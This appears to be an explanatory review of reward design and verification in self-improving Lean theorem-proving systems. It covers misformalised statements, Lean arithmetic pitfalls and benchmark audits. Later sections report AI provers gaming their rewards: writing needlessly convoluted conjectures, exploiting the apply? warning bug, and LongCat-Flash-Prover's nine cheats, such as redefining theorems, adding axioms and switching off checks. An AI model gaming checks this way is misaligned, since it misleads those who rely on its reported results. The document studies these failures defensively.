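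Schaul's agent could also earn points by proving the same theorem repeatedly. It receives +1 for each "verified new proof" of a statement in C, which, read literally, includes a second proof of a theorem it has already proved. The agent could swap two independent steps, or insert a step that does nothing, and earn another point. Rejecting exact copies would not prevent this, because the text is different each time. Schaul probably meant to reward each theorem only once, since he describes progress as a growing fraction of C with valid proofs.

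Paying once per theorem closes this opening, but it also gives no credit for a second proof with a new idea, which mathematicians often value. To reward those proofs, the builders would need a test for when two proofs are really different. Adamczewski and Bloom ran into this question when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra resolved three open Erdős problems more than once. They call it "a subtle and subjective matter", and their first impressions were:

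| Erdős problem | Verified proofs or disproofs | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 2 | 1 |
| #74 | 6 | 3 |
| #126 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The same work earns twelve points if the reward counts proofs, seven if it counts arguments and three if it counts problems. Counting the arguments required a mathematician's judgement, which a closed system doesn't have.

*Beyond Correctness* describes an automatic substitute that compares the earlier theorems two proofs rely on. If one proof uses A, B and C and the other uses B, C and D, they share two theorems out of four, for a similarity of 0.5. The method first discards the routine technical lemmas that nearly every Lean proof uses, because otherwise unrelated proofs would look alike. An agent rewarded for low similarity could still lower the score by adding an unnecessary step that uses an unrelated theorem, so the score works better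 for sorting finished proofs than as a reward.

In training, Dong and Ma weight each proof by one divided by the number of verified proofs of the same statement. Ten verified proofs of one theorem therefore have the same total weight as the only verified proof of another.

### Reaching the goal by widening the frontier

The reply in Schaul's story is that the agent can reach the Riemann hypothesis by widening the frontier, without aiming at it. Some mathematical results have indeed turned out to be useful for problems their discoverers never considered.

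The reply is stronger if the easy statements eventually run out. With a fixed C, the agent is eventually left with only hard theorems, and every lemma that shortens a hard proof helps it finish sooner. With an endless supply of easy statements, the agent can always earn a point in about 1.1 hours. An agent that maximises its count would then have no reason to prove a hard theorem until accumulated lemmas had cut the average time for a hard proof from 2,000 hours to about 1.1. Real training does not maximise the count so strictly, and an agent may try hard statements by chance, but the reward does not encourage it to.

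Chen and Li (2026) formalize the idea of an expanding frontier in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type is about as likely to prove one as the other. A conjecturer moves at random along these links to pick new theorems, and the prover trains on them. The main condition is that, for any finite group of theorems, a large enough share of its members' links lead outside the group. Under this condition and some assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

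This result strongly supports growth in the number of theorems, but it doesn't address which theorems the agent proves. An agent could double its stock of theorems about addition every week and never prove one about the zeta function. Chen and Li themselves call the size of this stock "insufficient as an objective", because the stock can fill up with closely related results, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems.

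That is a failure of Schaul's coverage condition, which the proof count does not enforce. If anything, the count discourages coverage, since the agent does best by staying with the kinds of theorems it can already prove. Schaul says the builders have to design the system to seek coverage, and he suggests guiding exploration with a sample of tasks that represents the observer's interests. In a closed system, somebody would have to supply that sample before the system was closed.

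### Systems that set their own problems

Researchers have built several systems of this general kind, usually with a conjecturer that writes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. In most of them, the conjecturer's reward depends on how often the prover succeeds. (Similar systems exist for tasks without a proof checker, where the reward is much less reliable.)

Schaul cites Minimo as a comparison for his Riemann example. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built it in 2024 to learn mathematics from axioms alone, without human proofs. It worked in three small domains: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. As it writes a conjecture, the system allows only symbols that keep the statement well-formed. It aims for conjectures that are hard but still provable, and for harder ones as the prover improves.

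Minimo got better at both posing and proving conjectures over a short run, five rounds by Dong and Ma's count. But even in that time, according to Chen and Li, its conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated instead of deeper. Lengthening a statement is an easy way to make a problem harder, and the reward could not distinguish that from a new idea.

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) starts from a language model that has already learned to write Lean proofs. The conjecturer receives a proved theorem and a lemma from its proof, then writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts to prove it. STP trains the conjecturer on the new statement only if between one and eight attempts succeed and the proof uses the lemma.

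Under this rule, the one-hour theorems in the earlier example would not count, because the prover succeeds at them 90% of the time. The hard lemmas would count, because it succeeds at them only 10% of the time. But the conjecturer is also rewarded for any other statement that is hard to prove, including needlessly hard ones.

Dong and Ma expected this and added what they call an elegancy filter. It divides the length of the shortest proof found by the length of the statement and removes the lowest-scoring 20% of conjectures. If two conjectures both have a shortest proof of 400 symbols, but one statement is 40 symbols long and the other is 400, their scores are 10 and 1, and the filter is more likely to remove the second. Using the shortest proof is sensible because padding one of the proofs does not improve the score.

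STP also discourages repetition. If each conjecture were rewarded separately, the best strategy could be to write only the kind with the highest reward. STP therefore weights conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook, a fixed dataset. This may not have been enough, since *LeanConjecturer* (2025) still lists among STP's problems a tendency to focus on a few topics despite varied starting statements.

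After generating 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook. The best earlier method, which trained only on proofs of existing statements, proved about 13%. A parallel experiment in another proof assistant, Isabelle, helps to explain the difference. At one stage, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the dataset's unproved statements succeeded, which gave the prover almost nothing to learn from. But at least 47% of the system's own conjectures had a proof.

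This is evidence for the defence, because easier problems that the system made itself helped it with problems that people had chosen. However, Dong and Ma judged their system by the problems people had chosen. A count of every proved conjecture would have given full credit to one of their own examples, which states that for whole numbers x and n, with n greater than 1, dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call the statement "somewhat unusual" and suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory, so any value it has is as an exercise.

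Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, ran this kind of training for longer to see what would go wrong (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). When the reward depended only on the prover's success rate, the conjecturer eventually learned to exploit it by writing artificially complex problems that taught the prover nothing, and progress stopped.

One sign of this was that the share of conjectures whose conclusion had the form "P or Q" rose to over 80%. Such a statement is true if either part is true, so adding alternatives probably lets a conjecturer make a statement harder to read and work with while keeping it provable. The conclusions also became much longer.

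Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), changes the reward in two ways. The conjecturer now writes each new problem as a step towards a particular unsolved one, and a third model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how cleanly stated the new problem is. Write s for the share of the prover's eight attempts that succeed, and g for the Guide's score between 0 and 1. The reward is

(1 − s) × g,

except that it is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Suppose that the prover solves a convoluted problem once in eight attempts, and the Guide scores it 0.2. The reward is 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clean, relevant problem with four successes and a score of 0.9 gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, although it is easier. Without the Guide, the convoluted problem would have won by 0.875 to 0.5.

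Bailey and colleagues tested SGS on 3,323 formal problems, mostly between school and undergraduate level. With the Guide, "P or Q" conclusions stayed about as common as in the original problems. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could solve in four attempts per problem. From curves fitted to the results, they predict that SGS would eventually reach a solve rate 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning.

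They also looked at the last 300 problems that SGS solved. As the prover came closer to solving each one, more of the practice problems written for that problem were suitably difficult. The frontier expanded, as in Schaul's story, but toward targets that people had chosen.

After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues identified flaws in the problems it had produced and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give problems with those flaws lower scores. They report that the details of these instructions made a great difference. In effect, an observer corrected the system's reward after seeing its output, which Schaul's observer cannot do once the system is running. The Guide did not change during training, and its instructions might not cover new flaws in the problems of a stronger conjecturer.

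### Scoring how interesting a theorem is

The Guide's rubric has a precedent from the 1970s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by following numerical scores for interest. A few hundred hand-written rules set the scores. AM started with simple ideas about sets, arrived at numbers and then prime numbers, and proposed some well-known conjectures about them, but it did not prove anything.

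Lenat found that AM produced less of interest the further it moved from its starting point. He thought his rules suited the ideas he had started with but not the new ones. This is a case of extremal Goodhart failure. Self-improving systems are especially prone to it because they are meant to move away from where they started.

Later programs relied on narrower tests. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) cites Siemion Fajtlowicz's 1988 work on Graffiti, a program that proposed conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines). Narrow tests are easier to define precisely than general interestingness, but they leave out more of what makes a theorem valuable.

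Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity that counts the theorems a prover can prove and any others within a chosen number of links of them. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but the first prover's are close together and the second's are spread over two separate areas, the second scores higher because it has more theorems within reach. They then design a conjecturer that picks new theorems to increase a related measure.

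This clearly improves on the plain count, because it would penalise an agent that proved a thousand variations on one fact about addition. But it treats all directions alike, so theorems near the Riemann hypothesis count the same as theorems in areas nobody cares about, and a large enough network has far more of the second kind. Rewarding diversity makes the agent less likely to miss an area completely, but it still doesn't represent what the observer wants.

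### What mathematicians make of large totals

Without a good automatic score, mathematicians have to judge the results themselves. In their survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), including the mathematician Terence Tao, write that a proof assistant's acceptance of a proof does not establish that the result is new or significant. Their list of the evidence needed to assess a claim separates originality, significance and outside review from correctness.

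Those distinctions matter for a release as large as the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, because that total could include a handful of important theorems or a great many. Buzzard's blog counted mismatches between papers and Lean code that month, but those are a separate problem, since a paper whose code matches perfectly can still prove something of no interest.

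According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao has also complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether a system solves half of the problems it tries or one in a thousand.

The Erdős problems show how much the results in such a count can vary. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects them. He writes that many of the ones AI has solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He doesn't say how many. He makes an exception for three: #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183. These were famous in their fields, with many papers and partial results behind them, and he calls their solution by AI a watershed. A count would score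 each of the three the same as a forgotten problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős* tries to fix this by choosing the problems first. From 652 open problems on the website, Bloom picked some that yielded 68 formal conjectures, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. He describes the choice as "very personal and subjective". Five AI models then each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none.

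With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the conjectures in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. One was problem #1, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Astra found a counterexample to his conjecture. An agent rewarded for each proof would have had little reason to spend the money this way while obscure problems remained unsolved.

Even a carefully chosen list leaves out some of what mathematicians value. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although experts would often regard such a result as the last word on the conjecture. The benchmark also tests only problem solving. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what a crucial lemma should state is often much harder than proving it.

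## When the formal statement is not the intended one

A mathematician who knows exactly which theorem to prove must still write it in Lean, and Lean cannot check that the formal statement matches the intended one, as Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Bugs aside, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

### From the page to Lean

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) follow a problem through five steps. Someone writes it in ordinary mathematical language, and a person or a language model translates it into a formal statement. A prover then writes a proof, the kernel checks it, and a program adds up the results. Only the kernel's check is mathematically certain. To see what goes wrong in the other steps, they audited five Lean benchmarks for AI provers.

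One problem, from a collection called ProverBench, was already wrong on the page. It concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation, because 1 + 16 − 1 = 16 = 4 × 1 × 4. Here u = 2, so the left side of the formula is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula has x and u the wrong way round. Swapping them gives 2 + √3, the first power.

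The translation into Lean added two more errors. It mentions u but leaves out the condition u = y − 2x, so u can be any whole number. It also requires the formula to hold for every n, although each solution should match only some n. Correcting the formula alone would not have fixed the statement. Lean accepted the statement because it was well formed.

Smaller slips can go unnoticed in the same way. If a translator mistypes a variable's name, one of Lean's default settings can create a new variable with the mistyped name without warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning that setting off when a language model does the translating.

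### Two ways to change a theorem by accident

In Lean, subtraction can change a statement's meaning without any visible mistake. If a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a − b must be one too, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 rather than −1. It treats other such cases similarly, for example by defining 2/0 as 0.

Take the school identity (a − b) + b = a. With a = 2 and b = 3, Lean computes

(2 − 3) + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3,

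which is not 2. A true identity has become a false statement, and no prover can prove it.

The same convention can make a false claim true. Only 5 satisfies x − 5 = 0 in ordinary arithmetic, but every number from 0 to 5 does among Lean's natural numbers. The false claim that at least two numbers satisfy the equation therefore has a very short proof in Lean. Declaring the variables as integers, which include the negative numbers, fixes both examples.

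Contradictory hypotheses do more damage because they make every conclusion provable. A theorem usually has the form "if these hypotheses hold, then this conclusion holds", and it is false only if the hypotheses can hold without the conclusion. Suppose the hypotheses are n < 3 and n > 5. No number satisfies both, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. The proof derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, then applies the rule that a contradiction implies everything. The same proof works whether the conclusion is that n is even or that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

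Conditions that nothing can satisfy can be harder to spot than n < 3 and n > 5. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, hosted by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. One definition in the collection required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, so x² + x + 1 has a coefficient of 0 for x³ and all higher powers. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The contributors fixed the definition by checking only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

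Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a case in CombiBench, another of their five benchmarks. In an early version of one problem, the translator tried to describe the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period, presumably forgetting about 0. Zero is a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the requirement, so the problem had a trivial proof.

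### What the benchmark audit found

Besides ProverBench and CombiBench, the audit covered miniF2F, ProofNet and FormalMath. Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort the faults into three classes:

- fidelity issues, where the formal statement does not match the intended problem
- evaluation loopholes, where the test accepts a proof that it should have rejected
- maintenance issues, such as a false source problem, or a statement that stops compiling or changes meaning when Lean's library changes.

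Within the first class, they separate statements that leave something out from statements that get something wrong. They describe statements that leave something out as weaker than intended and so easier to prove, but that depends on what is missing. One benchmark problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds. The Lean version leaves out the equality cases, which makes the problem easier. Leaving out a hypothesis usually has the opposite effect, because the theorem must then cover more cases and may become false.

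A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. The audit's example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. Even specialists can need a good deal of mathematics to work out how an omission affects a theorem.

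They ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. (One passage gives 399, but the abstract and the table of results give 398.)

The 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems do not show that 47% of the problems are faulty. Seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of miniF2F, so one bad problem can count several times, and a single statement can trigger several checkers. Most findings are only warnings. For example, a checker flags a division if it can't confirm that the denominator is never zero, though the guarantee may be somewhere it didn't check. When a language model reviewed the ProverBench findings, it dismissed 35% of them and kept every confirmed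 fault.

The certified findings are more solid, but half of them (199) concern ProverBench's practice of including statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The checkers also miss many faults, because no automatic rule can detect when the Lean version omits a hypothesis in the original text.

Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. On ProofNet, by contrast, the provers they tested did worse after people had repaired the weakened statements. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements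 are right.

### Three levels of misformalisation

*Formal Conjectures* classifies faults by where the meaning was lost. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, and the person writing the Lean version gets it wrong. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but relies on conventions that its readers know. At the source level, the text itself doesn't say what its author intended. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, in six types:

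| Level | Type | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | Leaving out a hypothesis that the text includes |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The text means "for all large enough N" but omits the phrase |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | A typo that entered the literature as people repeated the problem |
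| Source | Mathematical | 1 | A problem that is trivial as its authors worded it |

Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 faults found, or 87%. A Lean expert can find a translation error such as a misplaced bracket without knowing the subject. Source errors are harder to recognise, so their true share may be larger than this count suggests.

An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements avoids some of this bias. It found 14 unfaithful statements, a count that *Formal Conjectures* treats as a minimum. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were at least as hard, and four were unprovable. Only three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. The sample came from statements that are not open problems, including many simple tests of definitions, so the rate for research problems could differ.

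Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (*h1*, 2026) found more faults while trying to solve open problems. Their program, h1, keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until an outside checker accepts it or the money runs out. They ran it on 236 statements from Formal Conjectures marked as open. It settled eight, two of them only after the researchers corrected the statement, and exposed several misformalisations by finding short disproofs.

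One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians normally assume that any two points in such a space have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The formal statement left out this assumption, so it covered spaces for which the conjecture is false. Erdős problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle that a set of points can form. Its Lean version used a signed area, which can be negative, and let the same point be two corners, which makes the area zero. Another statement required the same answer for every N, although the correct answer changes with N.

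Questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof have another weakness. If a problem asks for the smallest n with some property, the prover must supply n and prove that it is correct. It can supply the expression "the smallest n with this property" and prove that this equals the smallest such n, and the kernel will accept the proof. Moalla and colleagues did not count such outputs as solutions, and they excluded or rewrote the statements that allowed them.

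The type of an answer can change what the question means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of completing 1 / 2 × 2 = ? in Lean. If the answer is the fraction 1, Lean works with fractions and the equation is true. If the answer is the natural number 0, Lean works with natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, so the equation is also true. The collection now fixes the type of the answer in advance.

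### When mathematicians have to settle the question

The only mathematical error in the table involves Erdős problem 728. The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! (n factorial) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

The question has an easy answer if read literally. If a = n, both expressions equal n! b!, so the first always divides the second. The gap a + b − n is then b, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős and his co-authors presumably wanted to exclude cases like this, but it wasn't clear from the wording how.

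Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, a system from Harmonic. Aristotle had worked from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but contributors to the Erdős problems website discussed what the question should be and agreed that it was only a partial result.

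The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second proof, which shows that for any two fixed multiples of log n, the gap can lie between them for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n. According to Sothanaphan, this is the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own.

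The first proof was as valid as the second. Only after it appeared did people work out what Erdős had probably meant and judge that proof incomplete. A closed system would have recorded the problem as solved on 4 January and had no reason to continue.

Accounts of another case, Erdős problem 124, differ on how much the formal statement mattered. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a version weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the fault until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't need it. The two accounts may describe different faults. The proof was an accepted error if the first account is right, but the fault made no difference if only the second is.

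Proofs in ordinary language avoid misformalisation, but then people have to check the argument as well as the question. Feng and colleagues (2026), in a Google DeepMind study, applied AI to 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as AI screening in natural language followed by human expert evaluation, and they report 13 successful outcomes. They warn against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Some of the 13 solutions already existed in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

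### Why rewards favour the wrong kind of mistake

In the Formal Conjectures sample, only three statements in 100 were too easy. The share among rewarded proofs can be much higher, because the agent is more likely to earn a reward when an error makes a statement easier, and usually earns nothing when an error makes it false or harder.

Let w be the fraction of statements with an error that makes them trivial, and assume that the prover always proves those. Let m be the fraction that it proves at its normal rate p, and suppose that the rest are unprovable. The share of accepted proofs that come from trivial errors is then

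w / (w + mp).

The sample suggests values of about w = 0.02 and m = 0.94, with the other 0.04 unprovable. (This ignores the smaller shifts in meaning.) The prover's normal rate is invented:

| Normal success rate (p) | Proofs per 100 statements | Share from trivial errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 4% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 30% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 68% |

The translations are equally good in all three rows, so the share rises because genuine proofs become rare while the trivial ones stay easy. Misformalisation is therefore most misleading on the hardest problems, which are often the ones the observer cares about. Formal Conjectures sensibly requires a manual inspection of the statement after any result on an open problem.

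Rewarding disproofs as well would let the opposite mistakes earn points. If the four unprovable statements were all false and easy to refute, the share of points from faulty statements would rise from 30% to 56%, at a normal rate of 5%.

The risk of misformalisation depends on where a self-improving system gets its problems. An agent that invents a conjecture directly in Lean has no original text to misrepresent, though the conjecture may still be worthless. Translation errors can occur in the collection C if someone translated its problems, or in the system's own work if it translates problems from books and papers. In the second case nobody outside the system reads the translations, and the system earns a reward for proving a statement that a mistranslation made easy.

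A translator can also drift from the intended meaning if its only feedback comes from Lean. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave several systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could search the library and revise its work after seeing Lean's error messages. 87.2% of its translations compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and passed a check of meaning by two language models. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed this check, and a majority judged 54 of them to be wrong.

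Zhang and colleagues then switched the agent's tools on and off in different combinations. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of these additional translations failed the check of meaning. An agent can remove an error by changing the claim, because the compiler doesn't check whether the translation keeps the original meaning.

Newer models are much better at this. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. Other models reviewed the 54 translations it rejected from the two newer models and classed only four as translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes.

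Better translation reduces w, but the selection effect remains. Suppose mistranslation makes only two statements in 1,000 trivial, and the prover proves both of them and 1% of the others. About one in six accepted proofs would still be of a statement made trivial by mistake.

### How well the remedies work

One way to check a translation is to translate it back. A second model, given only the Lean statement, writes it out in ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing condition, but it is less likely to reveal that a − b means something different in Lean, because "a minus b" looks right in both texts. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses back-translation as a baseline for its own method, which tests what follows from a statement. The paper reports that this method does better than checking whether a statement compiles or whether a prover can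 prove it.

Language models can also compare the two versions directly. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least nine out of ten. On 59 translations by Aristotle, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times (91.5%). The majority upheld 44 of its 46 acceptances and ten of its 13 rejections, so by their judgment it rejected three good translations and accepted two bad ones. Adding the second judge made little difference, since Gemini accepted 98.7% of what GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues caution that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

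In the benchmark audit, language models raised far more false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had them check 92 problems, many with known faults, for six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. False alarms are tolerable in training if statements are plentiful, because the system can discard every flagged statement, including the good ones. The 9% of errors it missed are more serious, because the prover may be rewarded for proving faulty statements.

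Another remedy is to have a prover try to disprove the statement. A short disproof of a famous open conjecture nearly always means that somebody has written it down wrongly, and this is how h1 exposed the Poincaré error. Formal Conjectures runs provers across the collection for the same purpose. This test catches only false statements. A statement with contradictory hypotheses is vacuously true, so it can't be disproved. To catch it, the prover has to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, which one of the audit's checkers attempts. Neither test detects a statement that is true and consistent but too easy.

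If a trusted Lean version already exists, a prover can try to show that it and the new version imply each other. The kernel checks both proofs, so a success is very strong evidence, but a failure may mean only that the search was too weak. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that their test had accepted as faithful to the same text, and the prover succeeded on 113 (62%). It succeeded on every pair whose versions had the same form after standard tidying, but on only 49% of the others.

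*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tries to avoid such false rejections by testing each statement against a set of auxiliary theorems. Definitions can be tested in the same way. For instance, a definition of "even" should let us prove that 4 is even and 3 is not. More than a third of the entries in Formal Conjectures are tests or basic facts of this kind. However, a definition can pass every test and still be wrong in a case the tests don't cover.

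Building the check into the workflow can help too. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that turns research papers into Lean proofs. Before proving starts, a separate reviewing agent compares each main theorem in Lean with the version people supplied. It can report a mismatch but can't edit the statement, and the agents that write proofs don't judge their own work. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers, but that result doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses an error. The system also still depends on people to supply the theorems.

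Researchers still measure the other methods against human review, but it is slow and reviewers disagree. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time. One dispute was over a theorem about a function that preserves multiplication. The Lean version didn't state this property separately because the function's type already guaranteed it. Two reviewers rejected the translation for leaving the property out, and the third accepted it.

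Formal Conjectures requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and outside experts audited its first release. The later audit still found at least 14 faulty statements in 100. The collection is valuable partly because people usually write and discuss its statements before anyone has a proof. When researchers announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, a Lean proof could be compared with an existing statement, so nobody could adjust the statement to suit the proof. People can prepare C in this way before a system closes, but they can't review problems the system translates afterwards.

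## When the proof checker accepts an invalid proof

Even if people settle the formal statement in advance, an agent can earn an undeserved point when the verifier accepts an invalid proof. This should be rare, because Lean's kernel is small and applies fixed rules. But the reward also depends on the software around the kernel, where the best-documented failures in training happened.

### From source text to verdict

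Before the kernel can check a proof, the elaborator has to translate the source text. During translation, it runs tactics, small programs that fill in steps. If the kernel accepts the translated proof, Lean adds the theorem to its list of accepted results. Another program, such as a text editor or a training script, then reports the verdict.

Lean's kernel can reject only what reaches it. Lean lets users write their own tactics, notation and commands, which run while Lean elaborates the file. Mathematicians find this useful, but it means a submitted proof can also be a program that runs alongside the checker.

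A proof can also contain deliberate gaps. The word `sorry` tells Lean to temporarily accept a step without proof. Lean gives a warning and records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

The Lean Language Reference sets out four checks, from the weakest to the strictest:

| Check | What it adds | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Everything the file imports, which may contain gaps |
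| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the proof's dependencies | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| lean4checker | Runs the saved proofs through the kernel again | The format of the saved files, and that no import has changed what the statement means |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox (an isolated environment), then rechecks it outside and compares its theorem with a trusted copy | The sandbox, comparator itself, the kernel, Lean's logic and the trusted copy |

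Which check to use depends on where the proof came from. The reference distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This rule makes sense for Schaul's system because training rewards any proof that passes, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

### The "apply?" fault

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a fault outside the kernel. The Lean command `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that might help with the current step. If nothing it finds completes the step, the command should leave a visible gap.

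Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, a second error could suppress the warning about that gap. Lean then reported success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. They count at least three affected proofs. One was for miniF2F, and the model's 7-billion-parameter version wrote the other two for PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

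In GasStationManager's *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Jason Rute explains that the kernel gave no protection because Lean can drop a theorem before the kernel checks it. In that case, "no errors found" does not show that a proof exists, so a checker also has to confirm that the theorem is there at the end.

The miniF2F problem was to show that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. For example, 2 and ½ have a product of 1 and a sum of 2.5. The theorem is true, but the model's proof relied on a standard inequality that the model had not proved and had written incorrectly. Thomas Zhu noticed that the code divided natural numbers instead of real numbers, so Lean evaluates 1/2 as 0.

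GasStationManager gave this proof to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked them to check it without Lean. Both flagged the `apply?` line, but they also rejected another DeepSeek proof that Lean's checkers had accepted, because they could not follow its tactics.

The count of three proofs is only a minimum. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) reran the 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some proofs contained no visible `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed four proofs found by ordinary sampling and 11 found by a tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed eight and 19, respectively.

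Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the tree search caused the higher counts. But even four false proofs would distort a score on this benchmark, where another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved only 18 of the 659 problems by ordinary sampling with 32 attempts at each problem.

### Nine ways to cheat

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives a clearer record of cheating during training. It describes a 560-billion-parameter model that learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. Around the 80th training step, the model's pass rate jumped, and the team investigated.

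The reward depended on whether the code compiled and whether the target theorem still had its original definition. The model could edit everything else in the file. Some of this freedom was necessary because a long proof often requires helper lemmas, but the model also found ways to change what the theorem meant or to avoid proving it.

The team identified nine patterns, which fall into three broad groups:

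| What the model did | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Changed the claim | Replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name; redefined a background concept; changed a definition that the problem relied on; gave a standard operation a false meaning |
| Assumed what it needed | Added an axiom; added a contradictory condition that applied to the whole file |
| Avoided the normal checks | Told the compiler to ignore the rest of the file; altered Lean's syntax or commands; used a setting that allows circular reasoning |

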